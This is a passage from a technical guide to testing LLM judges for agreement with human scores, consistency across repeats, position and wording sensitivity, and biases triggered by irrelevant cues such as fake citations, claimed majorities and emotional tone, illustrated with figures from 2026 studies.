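| 3 times as wide | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Tiwari doesn't report the spread of the human scores, but the published intervals put an upper limit on it. The interval around Qwen's bias implies that the differences between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Given the correlation of 0.34, the human scores must then have had a standard deviation of 23 or less, compared with 29 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The correlations would be at least 0.33 and 0.41 if corrected to a standard deviation of 29. They would be higher still if the human scores for GPT-2's responses had a standard deviation below 23. Narayanan found a correlation of 0.484 between Qwen2.5-7B and the SummEval experts, so a moderately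 narrow range of scores in Tiwari's study could explain the whole difference, though the tasks differ too.

Llama also gave these responses an average of 23 points more than people did, which the narrow range doesn't explain. By the same calculation, the standard deviation of its differences from the human scores is about 24 points, at least as large as the spread of the human scores. Giving every response the average human score would therefore have matched people's scores about as well as Llama did, even after subtracting Llama's bias. Part of the bias may come from the instructions. Tiwari describes a rubric for the judges that gives credit for clarity and relevance, but only a general quality scale for the people, who may have given a fluent wrong answer almost no points.

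The raters in the study agreed surprisingly closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs and a lowest of 0.939. In SummEval, two experts correlated at between 0.45 and 0.90, depending on which quality they were rating, and two crowdworkers at about 0.49. The three raters in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, averaged 0.71. A correlation of 0.967 means that each rater, working alone on a 100-point scale, usually came within about 4 points of the group's opinion. That could happen if most responses were plainly worthless and a few plainly correct, or if the raters had a detailed scoring key. Tiwari doesn't describe how the raters were recruited or trained.

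Even if agreement among the nine raters were a more ordinary 0.7, the highest expected correlation would still be 0.98, so noise in the human scores can't explain results around 0.3. The agreement figure matters because every number in the study depends on those scores. Publishing the nine individual ratings would let others check them.

Adding responses from stronger models would widen the range, but too wide a range can make the test too easy. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two chatbots under comparison grew. Almost any judge would do well on a test that mixes GPT-2 with a leading model, even if it couldn't tell apart two versions of the same chatbot. The responses should differ about as much as those the judge will grade in use, and testers should report the standard deviation of the human scores beside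 every correlation.

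## Measuring consistency: repeating, reordering and rewording

An agreement figure comes from one run of the judge, with the responses in one order and the instructions in one wording. Three tests measure how much the verdicts change when the tester repeats the run, reorders the responses or rewords the instructions. None of these tests requires human labels, so a tester can run them on many items.

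| Test | Settings | Statistic | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same item again | Order and wording fixed; caching off; 3 to 5 runs, at temperature 0 and at the temperature planned for use | Test-retest reliability | Whether a stable verdict is right |
| Swap the two responses | Wording fixed; caching off; temperature 0; at least two runs in each order | Flip rate and position bias | Mistakes that the judge makes in both orders |
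| Reword the prompt or change the score scale | Order fixed; caching off; temperature 0; as many wordings as the budget allows | Share of verdicts that change, or the variation in scores due to wording | Whether any of the wordings is a good one |

Caching has to be off because the service may otherwise return a stored reply without running the model, which would make any judge look perfectly stable.

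### Sending the same item again

A hosted model can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0. At that setting the model picks the most likely token at every step, which should make its verdicts repeatable. But the service processes each request alongside others, and this can cause small rounding differences that change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

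Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their judges three to five times at temperature 0 and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the runs. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge in the study. The average fell from 0.944 on MT-Bench to 0.913 on JudgeBench. If a judge picks A and B about equally often, two runs disagree on about (1 − alpha) / 2 of the items, which on MT-Bench is 5.6% for MiniMax and 0.4% for Qwen.

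*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of Gemini and Claude judges on one cloud platform, found a wider range. At temperature 0, it measured variation in 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku and in 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rising to about 40% on close calls. Decision models do well on this test. Subramanian sent 50 JudgeBench requests twice to each of five hosted decision models. Four made the same choice every time, and d1-ultra did so on 96% of the requests it completed. However, d1-ultra's probabilities moved by as much as 0.11, which could matter to someone who sends doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

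*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each comparison 50 times at temperature 1. Two low-cost OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared one pair of answers to each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority verdict for that question. The medians were much lower, at 4% and 6% for the two judges, but 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. The answers were close in quality (the judges gave both sets more than 9 out of 10 on average), so verdicts on ordinary items would probably be more stable.

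Yagubyan calls the minority share a "flip rate" and treats it as the chance that a rerun changes the verdict. The true chance is higher. If a question's verdicts split 70 to 30, the minority share is 30%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

At temperature 0, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to rounding and similar effects in the service. However, the study shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so the inputs were not identical. One question still had a minority share of 50% at temperature 0, which is about what shuffling would produce if the judge always picked the same position. Some of the reported random instability may therefore be sensitivity to order. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping the order fixed during repeats and testing the effect of order separately.

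Pointwise scores also vary between runs. In the same study, repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale, so if two answers are scored once each and get an 8 and a 9, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

### Does the task or the judge explain instability?

Yagubyan concludes that the type of task matters much more than the judge. Question category explained about 31% of the variation in minority shares, while the choice of judge explained 0.03%.

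The comparison is weaker than it looks. Sorting 29 questions into ten categories at random would explain 32% (9/28) of the variation on average if the calculation used one value per question, and less, but at least 16%, if it used both judges' values separately. Separate tests for each judge also found no statistically significant difference between categories. The judges had little chance to differ because there were only two, both from OpenAI. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, instability varied about fortyfold between judges.

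Consistency clearly depends on the individual item, as the jump on close calls shows. It is still unclear whether coding or writing questions are less stable as a group, and finding out would take far more than three questions per category.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make the results more stable. Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that reaching 95% took 11 runs. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs were not always enough. But these figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared judges' verdicts with expected orderings for 15 pairs of systems. Its main judge reproduced 12 of the orderings on every rerun, but only 8 held for every judge, and every judge contradicted 2. After a few runs, it is usually better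 to spend money on more items than on more repeats.

### Swapping the two responses

The swap test gives two statistics that people often confuse. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different response after the swap. Position bias is how far the first position's win rate is from one half. In the example below, two invented judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders.

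| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same response both times | 60 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Picks the first position both times | 20 pairs | 40 pairs |
| Picks the second position both times | 20 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wins for the first position, out of 200 verdicts | 60 + 40 = 100 | 60 + 80 = 140 |
| Position bias | 0 | 0.20 |

Order decides 40% of the pairs for both judges, but Judge X's preferences for first and second place cancel. In general, if F is the number of pairs on which the first position wins twice, S the number on which the second position does, and N the number of pairs,

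flip rate = (F + S) / N

position bias = |F − S| / 2N

so without ties the bias can never exceed half the flip rate. A low bias doesn't show that order is harmless.

Real judges differ in how evenly their flips split between the two positions. MiniMax M2.7 had a flip rate of 0.181 on MT-Bench but a position bias of only 0.020. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted flips on pairs of news summaries shown in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash split more evenly, with 68 pairs for the second position and 38 for the first.

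The flip rate also includes ordinary noise, since a judge that chose at random would flip on half the pairs, so the swap test needs repeats in each order. MiniMax changed about 6% of its verdicts when rerun in the same order and 18% after a swap, so noise explains only a minority of its flips. Qwen 3 8B changed 0.4% on a rerun and 19% after a swap, so nearly all of its flips come from the order.

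Qwen 3 8B has the highest test-retest reliability in Norman and colleagues' study, 0.992, but also the largest position bias, 0.192. A tester who only repeated items would have ranked it first despite that bias.

The exact size of that bias is doubtful. The paper defines bias as the distance of a position's win rate from one half, so 0.192 means that one position won 69% of the verdicts. But Qwen's flip rate on the same benchmark was 0.189, which would limit its bias to half that, about 0.095. Nine of the 17 judges have a published bias above half their flip rate. Frequent ties could inflate the published measure, but Qwen's 81% agreement with people makes that unlikely. A simpler explanation is that the figures record the gap between the two positions' win rates, which is twice the distance from one half. No judge's published bias exceeds its flip rate by more than 0.006, as this explanation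 predicts. If it is right, one position won about 60% of Qwen's verdicts, and almost every flip favoured that position. Qwen would still have the largest bias of the judges tested.

### Flip rates of small and large judges

| Judge | Parameters | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | – | – | 32.0% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 4 billion | – | 38.6% | – |
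| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | 18.9% | 36.7% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not published | 12.7% | 38.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 7.7% | 25.3% | – |
| Strongest decision models | 27 billion or not published | – | 7.7–12.9% | – |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | Larger models | – | – | 11.7–14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | 3.8% | 2.2% | – |

The MT-Bench figures and most of the JudgeBench figures come from Norman and colleagues. The figures for decision models come from Subramanian, and the LLMBar figures come from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The studies used different prompts, so small gaps between their results mean little.

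The flip rate depends as much on the benchmark as on the judge. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate roughly doubles from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, and Llama's more than triples, probably because a judge chooses by position when it can't identify the better response. Opus, which gets almost all of JudgeBench right, flips less there than on MT-Bench. A flip rate measured on easy pairs is therefore not a reliable estimate of the flip rate on hard ones.

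Across the eight main judges in *When the Judge Changes*, accuracy and flip rate on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because each percentage point of flip rate lowers the highest possible accuracy by half a point.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often the steady verdicts are right. Qwen 3 8B scored 64.5% on JudgeBench. If it was right on half of the flipped pairs, those contributed 18.4 points, and the other 46.1 came from the 63.3% of pairs with steady verdicts. It was therefore right on about 73% of the steady pairs. For Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, the calculation gives about 45%, which is worse than guessing, so removing that judge's position effects would still leave it wrong more often than right.

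When a judge may call ties, the flip rate alone is not enough, because the judge can reverse less often simply by calling more ties. A tester should report all four outcomes that *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates: the same winner in both orders, a full reversal, a tie in one order only, and a tie in both. Without ties, the four judges in that study reversed between 24% and 53% of 1,200 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, slightly above the 50% expected from random choices.

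Testers with three or more responses to a question can also look for contradictions. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits its preferences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, which is one in this example. The number can be zero even for a judge with poor criteria, such as one that always picks the longest response.

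### Judging both orders and calling conflicts ties

The common remedy for order effects is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the effect of a constant preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs undecided.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the remedy of judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict flips. On MT-Bench, it helped the judges that often reversed their verdicts. On LLMBar, where every pair has a better response, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points for every judge tested. Accuracy has to fall if ties count as wrong, because a single order gets half of the flipped pairs right and the remedy turns them all into ties. The drop equals half the flip rate. If a tie earned half a point, the score would not change.

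An evaluator comparing two chatbots can judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, or judge more pairs once. Suppose the chatbots are almost equally good and the judge changes its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order is swapped, about the rate for Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench. Choosing one order at random for each pair cancels position bias on average. The margins below apply to the difference between the two chatbots' win rates.

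| Design | Judge calls | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs, one random order each | 500 | ±8.8 points |
| 500 pairs, both orders, conflicts as ties | 1,000 | ±7.0 points |
| 1,000 pairs, one random order each | 1,000 | ±6.2 points |

Judging each pair in both orders is worth the cost if prompts are scarce. When prompts are plentiful, judging new pairs instead is a better way to separate systems of similar quality, unless the flip rate exceeds 50%.

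Recording a tie also discards how strongly the judge preferred a response in each order. If the judge gives one response a probability of 0.95 in the first order and 0.40 in the second, the verdicts conflict, but the average of 0.675 still favours that response. Averaging is possible with any judge that provides usable probabilities, but the gain may be small. Subramanian found that averaging changed the accuracy of four strong decision models by between −1.2 and +1.4 points on three sets of items, compared with using a single order.

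Extra ties are a particular problem when the differences between responses are real but modest. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied this problem with a different remedy, prompts that tell the judge to ignore citations and similar presentation features. It did not test order-swapping, but the risk of losing real differences to ties is similar. In 100 of the paper's pairs, both responses reached the correct answer, but one left out or weakened a supporting step. Two people independently preferred the complete response in 91 of these pairs.

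The prompts had five levels of strictness. At the fourth level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called ties in 28.5% of the comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0%. At the strictest level, which required a tie when the substance was equal, GPT-5.5 picked the better response only 2% of the time. The judges were still correct on at least 93% of the pairs with one clearly right and one clearly wrong response, so a test with only such pairs would have missed this problem. Ties rose even more sharply at the fourth level for Gemma 3 12B, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge still distinguished between more of the responses under strict prompts.

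Zhao and colleagues point out that a tie can mean that the responses are equal, that people can't tell them apart either, or that the judge has missed a real difference. A total tie rate combines all three cases. Before adopting any remedy that creates ties, a tester should run it on pairs where people agree that one response is modestly better and count the ties there.

### Rewording the prompt

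People often edit prompts, for example to fix a typo or replace "evaluate" with "assess". The rewording test measures whether such edits change the verdicts. Yagubyan tried two prompt templates on ten questions, with 20 runs per template for each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Chance alone would probably have changed one or two, since a 20-run majority isn't perfectly stable. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so the test varied more than wording.

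Each rewording must keep the original grading standard, and a person should check that it does. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ran five judges, one with 7 billion parameters, on every item under six conditions at temperature 0. One of its rubrics, called "strict", makes any material error grounds for rejecting a response. Testing this is sensible, but a judge that changes its verdict under a stricter rule may be following instructions correctly.

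For verdicts, the statistic is the share that differ from those under the original prompt, compared with the share that change on a plain rerun. For scores, it is better to split the variation into parts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, proposes scoring 210 responses under three wordings of the instruction and calculating

dependability = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(wording) + V(rest))

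where V stands for variance. V(wording) measures how much the average score moves from one wording to another, and V(rest) includes edits that affect some responses more than others. If the three variances are 0.994, 0.039 and 0.090, dependability is 0.89. In one of Zhu's simulations, the judge always repeated its score under a fixed wording, so a repeat test would give a perfect result. Its dependability averaged only 0.865, because the wording moved the scores.

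Three wordings are too few to estimate dependability precisely. In that simulation, 90% of the studies gave a dependability between 0.667 and 0.988. The relative error in V(wording) is roughly √(2 / (R − 1)) for R wordings, which is 100% for three and 47% for ten. Scoring 63 responses under ten wordings takes the same 630 calls as Zhu's design and measures the wording effect much more precisely, though it gives less information about the responses.

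When the score scale changes, the tester should compare the judge's rankings of the responses instead of its raw scores, since a 3 out of 5 and a 3 out of 7 don't mean the same thing.

### What item response theory adds

If a reworded prompt lowers some scores, a simple count of changes doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or just less precise. Item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can distinguish the two. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat each response as the student and each wording of the prompt as a question. The probability that a response gets a score of at least k is

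P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − b)))

where q is the quality of the response, b is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes an even bet, and a is how sharply the wording separates good responses from bad ones. Each wording has its own a and its own b for each score, while q is the same under all of them.

With a wording that has a = 2 and b = 0 for a score of 4, a response with q = 0.5 has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more. A stricter wording, with b = 1, lowers this to 27%. A blurrier one, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, lowers it to 56%, but also gives weak responses a better chance of reaching 4. A tester can correct for the stricter wording, but not the blurrier one, by moving the pass mark.

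Choi and colleagues ran seven judges at temperature 0 with the original prompt and three edited versions, which contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. To calculate prompt consistency, they measured the spread in quality among responses with the same score under each version, then divided the standard deviation of that spread across versions by its mean. They accept values below 0.1. They also report marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and want it above 0.7.

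No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini's prompt consistency on news summaries, where lower values mean less sensitivity to wording, was 0.04 for relevance and 0.06 for coherence, but 0.60 for fluency and 0.92 for factual consistency. A tester who checked only relevance would have concluded that wording barely affected this judge. More detailed instructions often made the judges less sensitive to small edits. On ratings of dialogue, moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability to 0.90 or more for all seven judges, but a 7-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

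These statistics can miss some errors. If a typo added one point to every score, the same responses would still share a score, and prompt consistency would be a perfect 0. The shift would appear only in the b values, so a tester should look at those too. And because the quality q is estimated from the judge's own scores, a mistake repeated under every wording counts as quality.

### Three statistics that describe the test items

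Zhu shows that three statistics from classical test theory, the older set of methods for checking exams, can reflect the test items more than the judge. Statistics of this kind are tempting for a small project because they need only one run and no reference labels.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist. Because Zhu set which points each answer contained, the correct verdicts were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers and gave readable verdicts for 180 of them; 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from the model's verdicts and once from the correct ones. The last three rows of the table use a pass mark of five points.

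| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20, an internal-consistency coefficient | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index at the pass mark | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual share of pass/fail decisions that are right | 0.928 | 1 |

A perfect judge would get mediocre scores on the first three measures, and on two of them it would score lower than the real judge. KR-20 measures whether answers that satisfy one checklist point tend to satisfy the others, which depends mostly on how the answers were written. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, though readers may mistake it for a probability. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a random sample from a longer checklist and counts the variation from that sampling as error.

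The near-tie on KR-20 is partly a coincidence, because the judge's KR-20 would have been about 0.47 if its errors had been scattered at the same rate. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

The same problem affects other reliability ratios. In Yagubyan's repeated scoring, differences between answers made up 55% of the variance and noise made up the other 45%. Noise had such a large share because the answers were all good, and the differences between them had a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points. With the same noise and a standard deviation of 2 points, differences between answers would have made up 92% of the variance.

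Zhu makes this objection to Choi and colleagues, who take a marginal reliability below 0.7 to mean that a model can't serve as a judge. Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a line of dialogue was understandable, a yes/no criterion that most lines may well meet. It is more likely that the lines differed too little on this criterion than that all seven judges were unable to assess it.

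A tester who has reference labels can calculate the same coefficient for them. If the labels score no better than the judge's verdicts, the coefficient is of little use for assessing the judge. The judge's error rates are more useful. It credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed 0.1% of the points they contained. Without labels, a tester can still measure the effects of repeating, reordering and rewording, and should report the spread of the scores alongside any reliability ratio.

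## Testing whether irrelevant details change the verdict

A perturbation test edits one of the two responses, or adds a sentence about it, in a way that shouldn't affect which response is better. Repeating, reordering and rewording, by contrast, leave both responses unchanged. If the verdict changes, the edit or added sentence is probably the cause. Irrelevant details are common in real inputs, because chatbots pad their replies and cite sources that don't exist, and a log may record which model wrote which response.

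### How the test works

The best-known collection of these tests is CALM, which Ye and colleagues published in 2025. It covers twelve biases. Lukassen and colleagues used the nine that apply to any pairwise judge and left out three that concern a judge's own reasoning or answers. Their version works as follows:

1. Take a pair of responses with a label for the better one, and put the better one first in half of the pairs.
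2. Ask the judge for a verdict.
3. Send the same prompt again, unchanged, to find out how often the verdict changes by chance.
4. Add one cue that shouldn't matter to one response and ask again.
5. Move the cue to the other response and ask again.
6. Count the changed verdicts for each placement and subtract the changes that occurred by chance.

One item asks for the last step in the life of a bird that hatches, grows and learns to fly. The worse response is that the bird leaves its nest. The test for authority bias adds a fake source, generated by GPT-4-Turbo, that does not improve this answer. One version cites a book, another a web address, and a third a 1994 interview in which Nelson Mandela reflects on the bird's departure.

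A model has to write these cues separately for each response, as it does for padding and changes of tone. Other cues come from a template. The majority cue adds a claim that, for instance, 90% of people prefer Assistant B. The famous-name cue replaces "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of an old, weak model and a strong, recent one.

### Why the cue has to go on both responses

A cue such as a citation can raise or lower a judge's rating of the response that contains it. If it raises the rating, it causes errors only when the worse response has it, and if it lowers the rating, only when the better response does. The table gives the accuracies that Lukassen and colleagues measured with invented citations.

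| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse response | Citation on the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of eight decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Median of five language-model judges from 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |

A tester who added fake citations only to the worse response would conclude that they make newer judges more accurate. CALM's examples add the citation to the worse response. This exposes the bias of a judge like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favors responses with fake citations, but hides newer judges' distrust of them. That distrust may not be a fault, since doubting an implausible source may be sound judgment. A test with real citations would help settle that.

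### Subtracting the changes that repetition produces

As in the swap test, some verdicts would have changed anyway. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt again. The robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the cue. The bias is the difference between them, which Lukassen and colleagues call the excess:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

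Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue on its own would change 20. When the cue is added to the prompts, chance reverses about 2 of those 20 changes, leaving 18, and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts. The tester counts 26 changes, so the robustness rate is 0.74, the consistency rate is 0.90 and the excess is 0.16.

The excess is smaller than the true effect of 0.20 because a verdict that changes twice, once by chance and once because of the cue, looks unchanged. If chance and the cue act independently, the excess equals the true effect multiplied by (2 × consistency rate − 1), which here gives 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16. The excess can be smaller than the true effect but not larger, provided that chance changes verdicts as often with the cue as without it.

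The subtraction can change how judges compare with one another. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) ran CALM's nine tests on six judges at a temperature of 0.7. Three were diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token at a time. Averaged over the tests, DiffusionGemma had the highest robustness rate, 0.879, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the lowest, 0.742.

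But Haiku also repeated only 80.7% of its verdicts on unchanged prompts, compared with 96.9% for DiffusionGemma. The excess is 0.065 for Haiku and 0.090 for DiffusionGemma, which reverses their order. Dividing by the correction factor gives about 0.11 and 0.10, so the cues probably affected the two judges about equally. Haiku's low robustness rate came mostly from noise, which is also a defect but needs a different remedy.

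### Fifteen judges and twelve tests

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, covering eight decision models, five language-model judges from 2026 and two from 2024. They added three tests to CALM's nine: padding the better response, adding a citation to it, and adding a neutral note as a control. Each judge received 13,251 prompts with a cue, and received each of 972 original prompts twice.

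A judge counted as biased on a test only if the whole 95% interval of its excess lay above 0.05, or 5 changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Requiring only statistical significance would have been too lenient, because even a handful of changes is significant for a judge whose verdicts almost never change by chance. Of the 88 combinations of decision model and test, 81 showed a statistically significant excess, but only 43 met the stricter rule.

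The table gives the excess per 100 prompts.

| Cue | Decision models | Biased, of 8 | 2026 language-model judges | Biased, of 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either response | 24 to 39 | 8 | 29 to 38 | 5 | 17 | 30 |
| Fake citation on the better response | 8 to 38 | 7 | 26 to 35 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Fake citation on the worse response | 8 to 18 | 7 | 9 to 32 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
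| Claimed majority for the worse response | 3 to 27 | 5 | 1 to 6 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Famous model's name on the worse response | 2 to 21 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Padding on the better response | 2 to 14 | 3 | 10 to 19 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Padding on the worse response | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Responses swapped | 8 to 24 | 8 | 1 to 6 | 0 | 37 | 21 |
| Broken reasoning that the judge overlooked | 1 to 12 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
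| Note about favourite foods | 1 to 6 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Identity note | 2 to 9 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral note | 2 to 5 | 0 | −1 to 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every decision model was biased on at least three tests, and Kev-4B, one of the two 4-billion-parameter models, was biased on eight. Size made little difference to the average excess, which was 13.4 and 11.7 for the two 4-billion-parameter models and 11.2 and 11.8 for the two 27-billion-parameter models. The two small models had different weaknesses. A claimed majority changed 19 verdicts per 100 for Kev-4B but only 4 for Tev1, the other small model.

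Solar Decide had the fewest biases, three, but it is not the safest choice because seven of its tests were inconclusive. It changed about one in ten verdicts when given the same chatbot prompt again, which widened its intervals. With 500 items, the measured effect of a cue has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points for a judge that never changes its verdict on a repeat and changes 2% of its verdicts under the cue. The margin is about ±3.9 points for a judge that changes 10% on a repeat and 12% under the cue, if the two kinds of change are independent. A tester therefore needs many more items to rule out bias in a noisy judge.

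The claimed majority biased the decision models much more than the model they were built from. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of 6 on this test, while they had 26 and 27. The cause could be fine-tuning, the different form of the request, or the lack of a written explanation. In one reply that Lukassen and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim about 90% of people and set it aside because popularity isn't a measure of accuracy. Decision models don't write explanations, so they can't include that step in their replies. Vote counts and model names should be removed from the input wherever possible before any judge receives it.

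Telling a judge to ignore a cue does not reliably remove the cue's influence. Every prompt in the study told the judge to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, but order still biased all eight decision models.

### Judges of 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that decision models are more biased than the language-model judges from 2026, and that their bias falls between that of the two 2024 judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The average excess across the twelve tests was 11.5 for the median decision model, 9.7 for the median 2026 judge, 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

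By that average, GPT-4o did slightly better than its successors. Between 2024 and 2026, the change was mostly in which cues matter. Order used to have a large effect and now has almost none. Adding padding or a fake citation to the better response had a modest effect on GPT-4o but has a large effect on every 2026 judge in the study. Part of that change may be an improvement, since adding redundant sentences to a clear answer makes it slightly worse.

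The median 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much per judgment as the median decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation of 90 to 540 tokens. Running the full set of prompts cost between $0.26 and $3.11 per decision model, and between $4.73 and $110.63 per 2026 judge. Anyone who uses a decision model can therefore afford to repeat the tests after each update.

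A second judge offers limited protection against these cues. When a cue changed a decision model's verdict on a prompt, it also changed the verdict of a 2026 language-model judge 27% of the time, compared with 10% on other prompts. Counting changed verdicts also misses part of the effect. In the tests with citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone and swapped responses, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of the prompts. These shifts could alter the result when someone uses the probability as a score, for example to rank drafts.

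### What the emotional tone test measures

Emotional tone had the largest effect on most judges. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered the median decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the accuracy of the 2026 language-model judges from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse response the same way made almost no difference. The median decision model kept 67% of its verdicts with a cheerful tone, which had the smallest effect, and 27% with a fearful tone, which had the largest.

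These numbers need careful interpretation because the paired responses in CALM differ only in style. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct responses, one clear and one deliberately poor in style. In a problem about the price of a pen, the worse response is slangy (it ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude") but reaches the right price. The emotional rewrite changes the style of the better response, and one angry rewrite opens by asking the user whether everything needs spelling out. Many people would prefer the slang to that, so a changed verdict may be reasonable.

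The label may therefore be wrong after the rewrite. Consistent with this, the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts flipped among the language-model judges, so some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed clarity as well as tone, and that determining whether the judges were wrong would require human judgments of the same pairs.

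The test shows that tone can outweigh clarity when both responses are correct, but not that an angry tone would lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. To check for that, a tester should rewrite pairs that differ in correctness, then ask two or three people to label a sample of the rewritten pairs.

### Three measures of length bias

Published figures for length bias range from almost nothing to very large.

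| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, on ordinary MT-Bench replies | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Effect of adding a fixed, harmless string to LLMBar responses | 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, about 0.13 for MiniMax judges |
| Subramanian | Accuracy on RM-Bench when the wrong response is the more elaborate one, minus accuracy when the right one is | −11 points for GPT-5.6, −13 to −33 for 14 decision models |

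The correlation between reply length and winning doesn't control for quality. If longer replies are better on average, a fair judge should produce a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero would suggest a bias against length.

The values are also surprisingly small. Chen and colleagues found that a program that uses only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. The verdicts of judges that match about 80% of those votes should also correlate with these features to some extent, although length is only one of them. An error in the calculation could explain the small values. The audit presents every pair in both orders. If the length difference kept its sign when the responses changed places, the two orders would cancel, and even a judge that always picked the longer response would have a correlation close to zero. Calculating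 the same correlation for the human votes would show whether the calculation is wrong.

The padding figure for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.547, is hard to interpret because *When the Judge Changes* gives no formula for it. Without padding, the model picked the wrong response in 53.7% of LLMBar pairs. If 0.547 is the share of pairs in which it picked a padded worse response, padding barely raised its error rate. If 0.547 is the share of verdicts that changed, padding overturned more than half of them. Reporting the unpadded figure alongside it would have removed the ambiguity.

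Subramanian's measure is the clearest of the three because its labels identify the right response regardless of style. On the full RM-Bench set, Jev scored 87.6% when the right response was more elaborate, 85.3% when the styles matched and 78.5% when the wrong response was more elaborate. The 9.1-point gap between the highest and lowest scores consists of a 2.3-point gain and a 6.8-point loss relative to matched styles.

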